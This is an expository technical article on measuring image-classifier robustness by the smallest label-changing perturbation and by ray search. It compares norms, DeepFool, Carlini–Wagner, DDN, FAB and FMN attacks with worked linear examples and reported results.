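# Measuring a neural classifier's robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes its label, and by line search along directions

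## What it means to measure the distance to a decision boundary

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, most often an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. It can correctly classify nearly every ordinary photograph and still change its answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) treated the search for them as a minimisation problem: given an image, find the closest image to which the classifier gives some other chosen label. The distance between the two images measures the classifier's robustness at that input. If the distance is large, all nearby images get the same label.

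Researchers look for the distance to a decision boundary in two ways. One is to search directly for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The other is to measure how far an input must move in a given direction before its label changes, then search for the direction in which that distance is shortest. Under the right conditions, both methods give the same distance.

### Scores, labels and the boundary

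A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a grey-scale image and three such values for each pixel of a colour image. The network computes a score for every class, and its label is the class with the highest score (the "argmax"). Most networks end with a softmax, which turns the raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to 1. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the label.

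*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Ties between lower-scoring classes do not count because they do not affect the label.

A perturbation is a vector δ that the tester adds to the input x. The tester may accept any other label (an untargeted change) or seek one in particular (a targeted change). The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted searches and reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. They consider an untargeted search a faster but often less accurate alternative to trying every target and keeping the smallest perturbation.

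With ‖δ‖ for the size of the perturbation, the definition reads:

minimum distance of x = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and x + δ is a valid input

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) defines the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an input x for any distance function and any set of valid inputs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses Euclidean distance and calls the size of this perturbation the classifier's robustness at x. It then divides each distance by the length of x and averages over the data to get one figure for the whole classifier.

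Some papers measure the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier's label differ from the true label of x, instead of from its original prediction. The two distances are equal when the classifier labels x correctly, but when it misclassifies x, the distance based on the true label is zero because no perturbation is needed.

### Four norms and one small example

A norm measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of coordinates that change. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner, like Croce and Hein, compute ℓ0 by counting changed pixels, so a pixel counts once whether one or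 all three of its colour values change.

Two input values and two classes are enough to make the norms disagree. Suppose the winning class leads the other by

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b

and suppose that this lead, the score margin, is 10 at the input x. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) alters the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. It therefore reaches the boundary when 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −10, which is the equation of a straight line. Exactly on the line the scores tie and the label changes only a hair beyond it, but the distances are the same in the limit. For the moment the inputs may take any value.

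In ℓ2, the point nearest to x on a linear decision boundary is the foot of the perpendicular from x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the perturbation that moves x there as −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², where w is the vector of weights. If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, the perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), and the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ = 10/5 = 2.

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any coordinate, so once one coordinate has moved by t, the other can also move by t without increasing the distance. Lowering both by t lowers the margin by 7t, so the distance to the boundary is 10/7, or about 1.43. The ℓ1 distance is the total change, so it is best to change only x₂, which has the largest weight. The perturbation is then (0, −2.5), and the distance is 2.5. The ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates changed, and it is 1 here because changing either coordinate alone is enough.

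| Perturbation that reaches the boundary | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 2.8 | **2** | 1.6 |
| (−10/7, −10/7) | 2 | 2.86 | 2.02 | **1.43** |
| (0, −2.5) | **1** | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (−10/3, 0) | **1** | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The minima of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns (in bold) lie in three different rows, and the last two rows have the same ℓ0 value. The perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that changes the label has a largest coordinate change of 1.6, which is more than the ℓ∞ distance of 1.43. Distances in different columns also can't be compared to judge robustness, so the classifier is not more fragile in ℓ∞ just because its ℓ∞ distance of 1.43 is less than its ℓ1 distance of 2.5.

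All three lengths follow from Hölder's inequality. A perturbation δ can reduce the margin by at most ‖δ‖p times ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so reaching the boundary requires an ℓp norm of at least 10/‖w‖q. The perturbations above attain that bound. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ‖w‖₂ = 5. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, which gives 3 + 4 = 7, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, which gives 4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same relation between norms to extend their method from ℓ2 to other norms. *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (2025), a paper on linear classifiers, likewise defines the margin at an input as the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

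With more than two classes, each class other than the winner has its own such line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), and the nearest may not be the runner-up's. Suppose a third class trails the winner by 12, and its weights differ from the winner's by a vector of length 8. Its line is 12/8 = 1.5 away in ℓ2, closer than the line of the runner-up, which trails by 10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compute this ratio for every class other than the winner and keep the smallest.

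*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows a similar contrast between norms in a real network, the image classifier VGG-19. As p grows, the perturbations of a photograph tend to spread over all the pixels, and as p approaches 1, they gather on a few. Croce and Hein find ℓ∞ perturbations unrealistic because they alter every pixel, and note that unconstrained ℓ0 perturbations alter few pixels but make obvious changes to them. Carlini and Wagner decline to choose which norm is the right one to minimise because, they argue, no norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

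### Distance along a ray

Any perturbation other than zero has a direction and a length, and one can ask about them separately. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, did so with a function of the direction θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which label(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ label(x)

This is the ray distance. Dividing by ‖θ‖ gives the direction unit length, so only its orientation matters. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines g as an infimum, which handles the tie on the boundary, and lets it be infinite when the ray never meets another label. For a targeted change, the distance is instead the smallest λ at which the target label appears.

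In the example, with θ scaled to length 1 in ℓ2, the margin falls by 4 per unit along (0, −1), so the ray distance is 10/4 = 2.5. Along (−1, 0) it is 10/3. Along (1, 0) or (0, 1) the margin grows, so the ray distance is infinite. The direction opposite the weight vector, (−0.6, −0.8), lowers the margin by 5 per unit, so its ray distance is 2. For a ray at an angle φ below 90 degrees to that direction, the ray distance is 2/cos φ, which is 4 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the ray never reaches the boundary.

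The smallest ray distance equals the minimum ℓ2 distance for every classifier. Any perturbation δ that changes the label lies on the ray in its own direction, at distance ‖δ‖₂, so the ray distance in that direction is at most ‖δ‖₂. The smallest ray distance therefore cannot exceed the minimum distance. Conversely, for every finite ray distance there is a label-changing perturbation of that length, or of a length arbitrarily close to it, so the minimum distance cannot exceed the smallest ray distance.

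The argument works for another norm only if θ has unit length in that norm. For ℓ∞, its largest absolute entry must be 1, and for ℓ1, its absolute entries must sum to 1. For example, when the directions (−3, −4) and (−1, −1) are scaled to unit ℓ2 length, their ray distances are 2 and 2.02, so the first gives the shorter distance. When they are scaled to unit ℓ∞ length, their ray distances are 1.6 and 1.43, so the second gives the shorter distance, even though each ray still meets the boundary at the same point.

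Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, divide each direction by its ℓ2 length, although they judge success in ℓ∞. This does not harm the search, because they try only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. In d dimensions these all have ℓ2 length √d, so the scaling multiplies every ray distance by the same factor. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses such directions without scaling them, so its radius is the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.

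The ℓ0 size of a perturbation is the number of coordinates it changes, which is the same all the way along a ray. It depends only on the direction, so no scaling can convert the ray distance into an ℓ0 distance.

The distance depends on the limits on the input as well as the norm. In the example, moving x to (3, 2) and setting b = −7 keeps the margin at 10. If each input must stay between 0 and 5, lowering x₂ to 0 removes only 8 from the margin and lowering x₁ to 0 removes only 9, so changing a single coordinate cannot change the label. The ray distance is therefore infinite along both axis directions, and the ℓ0 distance rises from 1 to 2. The ℓ1 distance rises to 2.67, while the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances don't change because their solutions lie within the limits.

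A tester can enforce such limits by stopping the ray at the edge of the permitted range. The smallest ray distance then still equals the minimum distance, because the straight line between two valid inputs never leaves that range. Chen and Gu instead use clipping, which holds a coordinate at its limit while the others keep moving. Along the direction (−1, −4) from (3, 2), x₂ reaches 0 with 0.5 of the margin left. A ray that stops there never reaches the boundary, so its ray distance is infinite. With clipping, x₁ keeps decreasing and the ray reaches the boundary at a nominal distance of 2.75, but the resulting perturbation, (−0.67, −2), has an ℓ2 length of only 2.11. After clipping, one should therefore measure the length of the perturbation itself instead of using the nominal distance.

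### What the tester can see

With gradient access, which papers call the white-box setting, the tester knows the network's weights and can compute how each score changes with each input value. In the linear example, the gradient is (3, 4), and the gradient and margin are enough to calculate the distance to the boundary. With score access, the tester sees only the scores but can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change.

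A tester who sees only labels learns much less. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the margin from 10 to 9.97 but leaves the label the same, so the test shows nothing about which way to go. As a function of the input, the label is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary. The ray distance is useful because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it usually varies continuously, so a slight turn of θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly. The tester can also compute it from labels alone, by testing points along the ray.

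Researchers call label-only access the hard-label or decision-based setting, but they use "black-box" in different ways. Chen and Gu use it only for score access, while Ma and colleagues use it for both score and label-only access. Researchers usually measure a method's effort in queries, where one query is one evaluation of the model. Studies that use gradients count each forward pass and each backward pass as one query.

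The search algorithms are called attacks, even when they are used only for measurement. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A fixed-budget attack searches for any label-changing perturbation with norm at most ε, a limit set in advance.

### Why a distance that a search finds is an upper bound

A formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a linear classifier, but there is no such formula for neural networks in general. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* called the exact computation hard and used an approximation instead, and Mickisch and colleagues call it intractable for deep networks.

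A search returns a perturbation that changes the label. The minimum distance is the smallest norm of any such perturbation, so the norm of the one returned is an upper bound on it. In the linear example, a tester who tried only the axis directions would report 2.5, although the true ℓ2 distance is 2. A ray search can also overestimate the distance to the boundary along the ray itself. If the boundary is curved, a ray may cross into another label, come back out and cross again, and a tester who takes large steps can miss the first crossing. The reported distance is still an upper bound on the minimum distance.

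Finding a small perturbation that changes the label proves that the classifier is fragile at that input, but finding only a large one may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. For example, a training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples with their own attacks for every image they tried on networks trained this way, which showed that the low success rate reflected the weakness of the earlier searches.

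Comparisons of measured distances are also uncertain when those distances are only upper bounds. Mickisch and colleagues report that the boundary moves closer to the images during training, but they measure each distance by the size of the perturbation DeepFool returns, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that DeepFool finds the smallest one. The average could fall because the boundary approaches the images or because the search works better on a network late in its training. The first explanation seems to me much more likely, since the decline appears in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and in several architectures. Confirming it would also require a lower bound, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, and Carlini and Wagner warn that such proofs are substantially harder to carry out.

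## From 2013: finding the smallest perturbation with gradients

The minimum distance is hard to find because the perturbation must change the label, and the label has no gradient to follow. The methods in this section therefore work with the network's scores, which have gradients.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. For an image x and a target label l, they minimised

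c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to l. It is large while the network favours another label and falls towards zero as l takes over. They ran the minimisation with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and repeated it for different values of the constant c.

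The linear example from the previous section, with a margin of 10 and weights (3, 4), shows the effect of the constant c. The best perturbation points along (−0.6, −0.8) whatever the value of c, and the boundary is at a distance of 2. With c = 0.1 the minimiser is 2.78 from x, well past the boundary, and with c = 1 it is 2.28 away. At c = 2.5 it is exactly on the boundary, and for any larger c it falls short of the boundary and the label stays the same. The tester therefore needs the largest c that still changes the label. The paper specifies the minimum c, which looks like a slip, since c multiplies the norm. Carlini and Wagner describe the search as one for the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

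The penalty method is exact if the loss is convex. A neural network's loss generally isn't, so the optimiser can stop at a local minimum and return a perturbation longer than necessary.

Szegedy and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. On average, a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, which is an ℓ2 length of about 1.6 (0.058 × √784), was enough to mislead a network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64%. A linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% needed a change of 0.062 per pixel, so the far more accurate network was no more robust.

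### DeepFool: treating the boundary as flat

DeepFool needs no constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the classifier near the current point with its linear approximation, move to the nearest point on the boundary of that approximation, and repeat. For two classes with score margin f, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

The steps stop when the label changes. Since they often end on the boundary, the final perturbation is their sum multiplied by 1.02, which moves the point across. With more than two classes, each step goes to the nearest linearised boundary.

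In the linear example, the first step is −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), the shortest perturbation from the previous section. One step gives the exact answer because the classifier is its own linear approximation. Multiplying the step by 1.02 then gives a reported length of 2.04.

Adding δ₁² to the margin curves the boundary, and the margin becomes 10 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ + δ₁². The margin and gradient at x are unchanged, so the first step is the same, but it now leaves a margin of 1.44. The gradient at the new point is (0.6, 4), and the second step leads to (−1.25, −1.95), where the margin is below 0.003 and further steps would barely move the point. This point is 2.32 from x. The nearest point on the curved boundary is (−0.76, −2.07), at a distance of 2.21, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by 5% even before the final multiplication. The error arises because DeepFool makes the second step as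 short as possible without accounting for the total distance from x.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the penalty method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On one network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 3.0% of the length of the image, compared with 3.9% for the penalty method, and DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image instead of more than 7 seconds. On a second network, the perturbations were almost equal, at 2.3% for DeepFool and 2.4% for the penalty method, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the penalty method took more than 50. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps.

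Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed how a crude estimate of robustness can mislead. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, according to the sign of the loss gradient. They retrained a network on images altered this way and tracked its robustness with both this method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign estimates exaggerated the effect of the retraining. The DeepFool estimates also showed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which the fast gradient sign estimates did not show.

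### Carlini and Wagner: a better penalty

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty but changed the loss. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0)

The second term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score. Once it reaches zero, only the perturbation's length is left to reduce. The constant now multiplies the loss instead of the norm, so a larger c puts more weight on changing the label. In the linear example, the minimiser for c = 0.4 is 1 away from x, halfway to the boundary. For c ≥ 0.8, it is exactly 2 away, on the boundary.

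If c is too large on a real network, the first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible but do almost nothing to keep the perturbation short, and gradient descent ends at a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. They look for this c by binary search and run a full minimisation at each value, which makes the attack slow.

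Carlini and Wagner chose their loss by testing seven candidates. The best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst because of the softmax. Along the line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

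The same weakness explains why defensive distillation had looked so effective. The training method made the logits nearly a hundred times larger. The softmax then gave the winning class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, and L-BFGS failed because it relies on that gradient. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS works again with their loss.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. To ensure this, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which is in that range for any w, and search over w. This change of variables mattered less than the choice of loss.

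Gradient descent makes little progress on the ℓ∞ norm, because the gradient acts only on the largest change. Each step shrinks one coordinate while another grows, and the next step does the reverse. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and reduces τ by a tenth whenever all changes are below it. The ℓ0 attack repeats the ℓ2 attack on a shrinking set of pixels.

With the easiest target for each MNIST image, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack found perturbations with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.36, against 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.17 and 0.85. Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact running times because they had optimised some of the programs more than others, but they reported that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

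### Decoupling Direction and Norm

Most of that cost goes into finding c. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, plotted the best constant for each MNIST image and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a range of about 65,000 to 1. Their method, DDN, has no such constant. It keeps a radius ε, and the gradient decides only the direction. Each iteration has four parts:

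1. From the current point, take a step of length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy, away from the true label.
2. If the current point already has a different label, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, which projects it onto a sphere around x.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

Rony and colleagues start with a radius of ε = 1 and set γ = 0.05. They chose this γ so that 100 successive reductions could shrink the radius to the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one pixel altered by one level.

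In the linear example, the first gradient points the right way, so the search only has to find the length. The radius grows by 5% a step and passes 2 at the fifteenth step, where it is 2.08 and the label changes. It then drops to 1.97, where the label changes back, and rises to 2.07, where the label changes again. Each such pair of steps multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radii that change the label shrink slowly towards 2, and by the forty-fifth step the smallest is 2.002. When the boundary is curved, the gradient steps also move the point around the sphere between these adjustments.

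The next table gives results for untargeted changes to 1,000 images from each collection. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The means exclude failed searches, and DeepFool failed on 25% of the MNIST images.

| Images | Attack | Mean ℓ2 distance | Gradient computations | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 857 |
| | DeepFool | 1.969 | 98 | not given |
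| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| | DeepFool | 0.180 | 25 | not given |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.469 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| | DeepFool | 0.380 | 41 | not given |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.362 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

DDN matched or nearly matched the Carlini–Wagner distances with a small fraction of the computation. Carlini and Wagner had found DeepFool's perturbations five times as long as their own on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as long on ImageNet, but in this table they are only 16% longer on CIFAR-10 and are shorter on ImageNet. Both teams used the same network architectures, so the most likely cause is the software. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues took theirs from a public library. I wouldn't treat either paper's ratios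 as a property of the algorithm.

DeepFool's main weakness was that it could greatly overestimate the robustness of networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. Rony and colleagues tested one such network on MNIST and measured the share of images it still classified correctly under perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.5. The share was 93.1% with DeepFool, 69.9% with DDN, and 67.3% with the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image.

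### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linear approximation and added the missing pull towards the original input. Their method, FAB, covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. At each step it projects two points onto the linearised boundary, the current point xᵢ and the original x, and takes a weighted average:

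xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) · projection of xᵢ + α · projection of x

The weight α is the current point's distance to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of the two points' distances, capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the weight stays on the current point because the linear approximation is most reliable near it.

In the curved example, FAB's first step is the same as DeepFool's because the current point starts at x. At the second step, the current point projects to (−1.25, −1.95), where DeepFool would go, and x projects to (−0.31, −2.09). With α at its cap of 0.1, the weighted average of these projections is 2.28 from x, compared with 2.32 for DeepFool's point and a true distance to the boundary of 2.21. In practice, FAB also lengthens each projection step slightly (by 5% on the smaller images) to cross the boundary.

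The two methods also handle the limits on pixel values differently. DeepFool projects onto the linearised boundary and then clips to the permitted range, which can move the point off the boundary. Croce and Hein find the nearest point of the linearised boundary within that range, which takes about as much computation as sorting the pixels. If no point of the boundary lies in the range, they move to the corner of the range closest to the boundary.

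FAB has no radius to adjust. When the label changes, it moves the point a tenth of the way back towards x and restarts the projections from there. Otherwise, the next projection moves the point towards the boundary again. At the end, a short search along the line between x and the best point found shortens the perturbation further where possible.

The size of the gradient has no effect on the projection, and neither does multiplying all the scores by a constant. Croce and Hein show why this matters by comparing FAB with projected gradient descent (PGD) on a CIFAR-10 network that its designers had presented as robust. PGD is a fixed-budget attack that repeatedly steps along the loss gradient and projects back into the permitted region. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, PGD on the cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only to 90.2%. Dividing the scores by a million, which doesn't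 change the labels or the decision boundaries, lowered the accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered the original network's accuracy to 0.3%.

For the broader comparison, Croce and Hein averaged the share of images still classified correctly across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five perturbation limits for each. A stronger attack leaves a lower share. In ℓ2, FAB with ten random restarts left 36.4%, the Carlini–Wagner attack 45.1% and DeepFool 56.1%. FAB took 1,209 seconds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Carlini–Wagner took 3,691. PGD did slightly better than FAB in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on larger images from a restricted version of ImageNet. But PGD needs a new run for every limit, while one run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image and so covers all limits.

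### Fast Minimum-Norm attacks

DDN's adjustable radius is simpler than FAB's double projection and takes less computation per step, but it works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extended it to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. They argue that rescaling every perturbation to length ε, as DDN does, hinders the search in other norms, especially the sparse ones. Their method, FMN, therefore projects onto a ball of radius ε instead of a sphere, which leaves perturbations shorter than ε unchanged.

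FMN's rule for the radius depends on whether the search has succeeded yet. Before the first label change, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the margin and its gradient:

ε = ‖δ‖p + margin / ‖gradient‖q

where the q norm is the dual of the p norm. In the linear example the first estimate is 0 + 10/5 = 2 for ℓ2 and 10/7 for ℓ∞, both exact, whereas DDN's radius took fifteen steps to reach the boundary. After the first success, the radius shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ whenever the current point has a new label and grows by 1 + γ whenever it doesn't. A success also caps ε at the smallest norm found so far. γ itself decays towards zero over the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.

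The attack then takes a gradient step on the logit margin, as in the Carlini–Wagner loss, and projects the perturbation back into the ball of radius ε. For ℓ2, the projection scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer. For ℓ∞, it caps the size of each coordinate at ε. For ℓ1, it uses a known fast algorithm, and for ℓ0, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. Finally, the attack clips the perturbed input to the valid range.

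On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, FMN's clearest gain was in ℓ1, where its median distance was 3.04, against 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ2 the four methods were close: 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. These figures are based on the best of many runs per image, with different settings or starting points. When Pintor and colleagues used one setting for all images, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.66 for DDN, 0.67 for FMN and 0.86 for Carlini–Wagner.

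FMN took 25 milliseconds per query on this network, about the same as DDN, while FAB took 84. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes as queries. FMN needed 28 queries on average to come within 10% of its final ℓ2 distance, DDN needed 13 and Carlini–Wagner needed 67. On one robust MNIST network, DDN found a median distance of 0.79, while FMN did worse, with 0.94. Pintor and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients and flat regions around the images. Because the results are mixed, a careful tester runs several attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image.

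### Which methods are still in use

In 2021 Pintor and colleagues left the original penalty method and DeepFool out of their experiments. They describe DeepFool as fast but not competitive in the distances it finds. *HO-FMN* (2024) still uses the FMN algorithm and automates the choice of its settings.

FAB is still routinely used as one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, an ensemble Croce and Hein published in 2020. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report that RobustBench, a common public benchmark of robust models, still ranks models by AutoAttack. They propose using ensembles made up entirely of minimum-norm attacks instead. They divide a limited number of queries among the attacks so that the ensemble comes as close as possible to the smallest distances found by a larger pool of attacks. Current evaluation is therefore still based on the problem Szegedy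 and colleagues posed in 2013, but it no longer uses their penalty method.

### What the objectives ignore

All these methods rank label-changing perturbations by a single number, and very different perturbations can have the same number. In the linear example, (0, −2.5) and (−2.4, −0.7) both reach the boundary and have an ℓ2 length of 2.5, but the first changes one input value and the second changes two. On an MNIST image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1 can switch one pixel from black to white or change all 784 pixels by 0.036 each.

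Another norm would distinguish those two images, but none of the four norms depends on where the changes are. If a perturbation alters twenty pixels in a cluster, moving the same twenty changes to pixels scattered across the image leaves its ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes unchanged. An objective that rewards only a small norm therefore scores both perturbations the same.

The objectives also favor no particular direction. A search returns one point across the boundary, and the distance to that point doesn't show how far away the boundary is in other directions. The experiments in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed how large the difference can be. A well-chosen change of 0.058 per pixel could make the two-layer network misclassify images, but the network made no errors under random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the standard deviation was 0.3, about five times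 the average smallest perturbation, it misclassified only 5% of the images.

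## From 2016: how far the boundary lies in other directions

Two classifiers with the same minimum distance from an input to the boundary can differ in every other direction. For example, an input with two coordinates might be 2 away from the boundary. If the boundary is a straight line, half of all directions never cross it. If it is a circle of radius 2 around the input, every direction crosses it at 2. A random perturbation of length 2.1 always changes the label when the boundary is the circle, but only about one time in ten when it is the line. The difference is far larger with thousands of coordinates.

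### A random direction and a flat boundary

For the linear classifier in the first section, the ray distance was 2/cos φ, where φ is the angle between the ray and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. If the minimum ℓ2 distance is r instead of 2, the ray distance is r/cos φ. This formula holds in any number of dimensions d, but the usual size of cos φ depends on d.

Suppose a tester picks a unit vector at random, with all directions equally likely. The choice of axes makes no difference, so let the first axis point along the shortest perturbation. Then cos φ is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so cos φ has a typical size of 1/√d. Hence

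typical ray distance ≈ r / (1/√d) = r√d

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. Half of all rays never reach the boundary, because every direction is as likely as its opposite and cos φ is negative for one of the two.

For large d, cos φ closely follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. Half of its values lie within 0.67/√d of zero, so the median distance among the rays that reach the boundary is about 1.48r√d, or 82r on CIFAR-10. Their mean distance is infinite, because rays almost parallel to the boundary can be arbitrarily long. On CIFAR-10, only about one direction in 70 million reaches the boundary within 10r.

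Rony and colleagues' attack found a mean minimum distance of 0.148 on a CIFAR-10 network. If the boundary were flat and pixel values had no limits, the median distance along random rays that reach it would be about 12. That is a root-mean-square change of 0.22 across the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be easily visible.

For a linear classifier with two classes, r and d determine how the distance to the boundary varies with direction, so measuring it in other directions adds no information. Such measurements can be informative for a neural network, because its boundary may bend and several classes may have boundaries near the same input.

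### Random subspaces and curvature

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the calculation to curved boundaries and to subspaces. The method picks m random directions and looks for the smallest combination of them that changes the label. When m equals the input dimension d, the size of this perturbation is the minimum distance to the boundary. When m = 1, it is the distance to the boundary along a random line. The line is searched in both directions because a single ray has a one-in-two chance of pointing away from a flat boundary and never reaching it.

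For a linear classifier, a perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space changes the output only through the part of the weight vector that lies in the subspace. On average, the squared length of that part is m/d of the full vector's squared length, so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about r√(d/m), where r is the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation. A random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore contains a label-changing perturbation only about 10 times as long as the shortest one. With two classes and m of at least 250, the distance is between 0.89 and 1.14 times r√(d/m) with a probability of at least 90%. For a single random line, the range guaranteed with the same probability is much wider, from 0.31 to 33 times r√d.

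For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. At each point they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within one region. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is 1/κ, and a flat boundary has κ = 0. Their result requires

κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ is a constant close to 1 for large m and much larger for small m. Under this condition the distance in the subspace still grows as r√(d/m), with bounds that are 12.5% lower and 45% higher than for a flat boundary.

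The factor m/d arises because a perturbation in the subspace has to travel about r√(d/m) to reach the boundary. Over a length L, a surface of curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κL²/2, which here is κr²d/(2m). This must be small compared with r, so κr must be small compared with m/d. For m = 0.01d, the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the minimum distance. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, it must be more than 15,000 times the minimum distance, so the √d rule for single directions depends on a very strong assumption.

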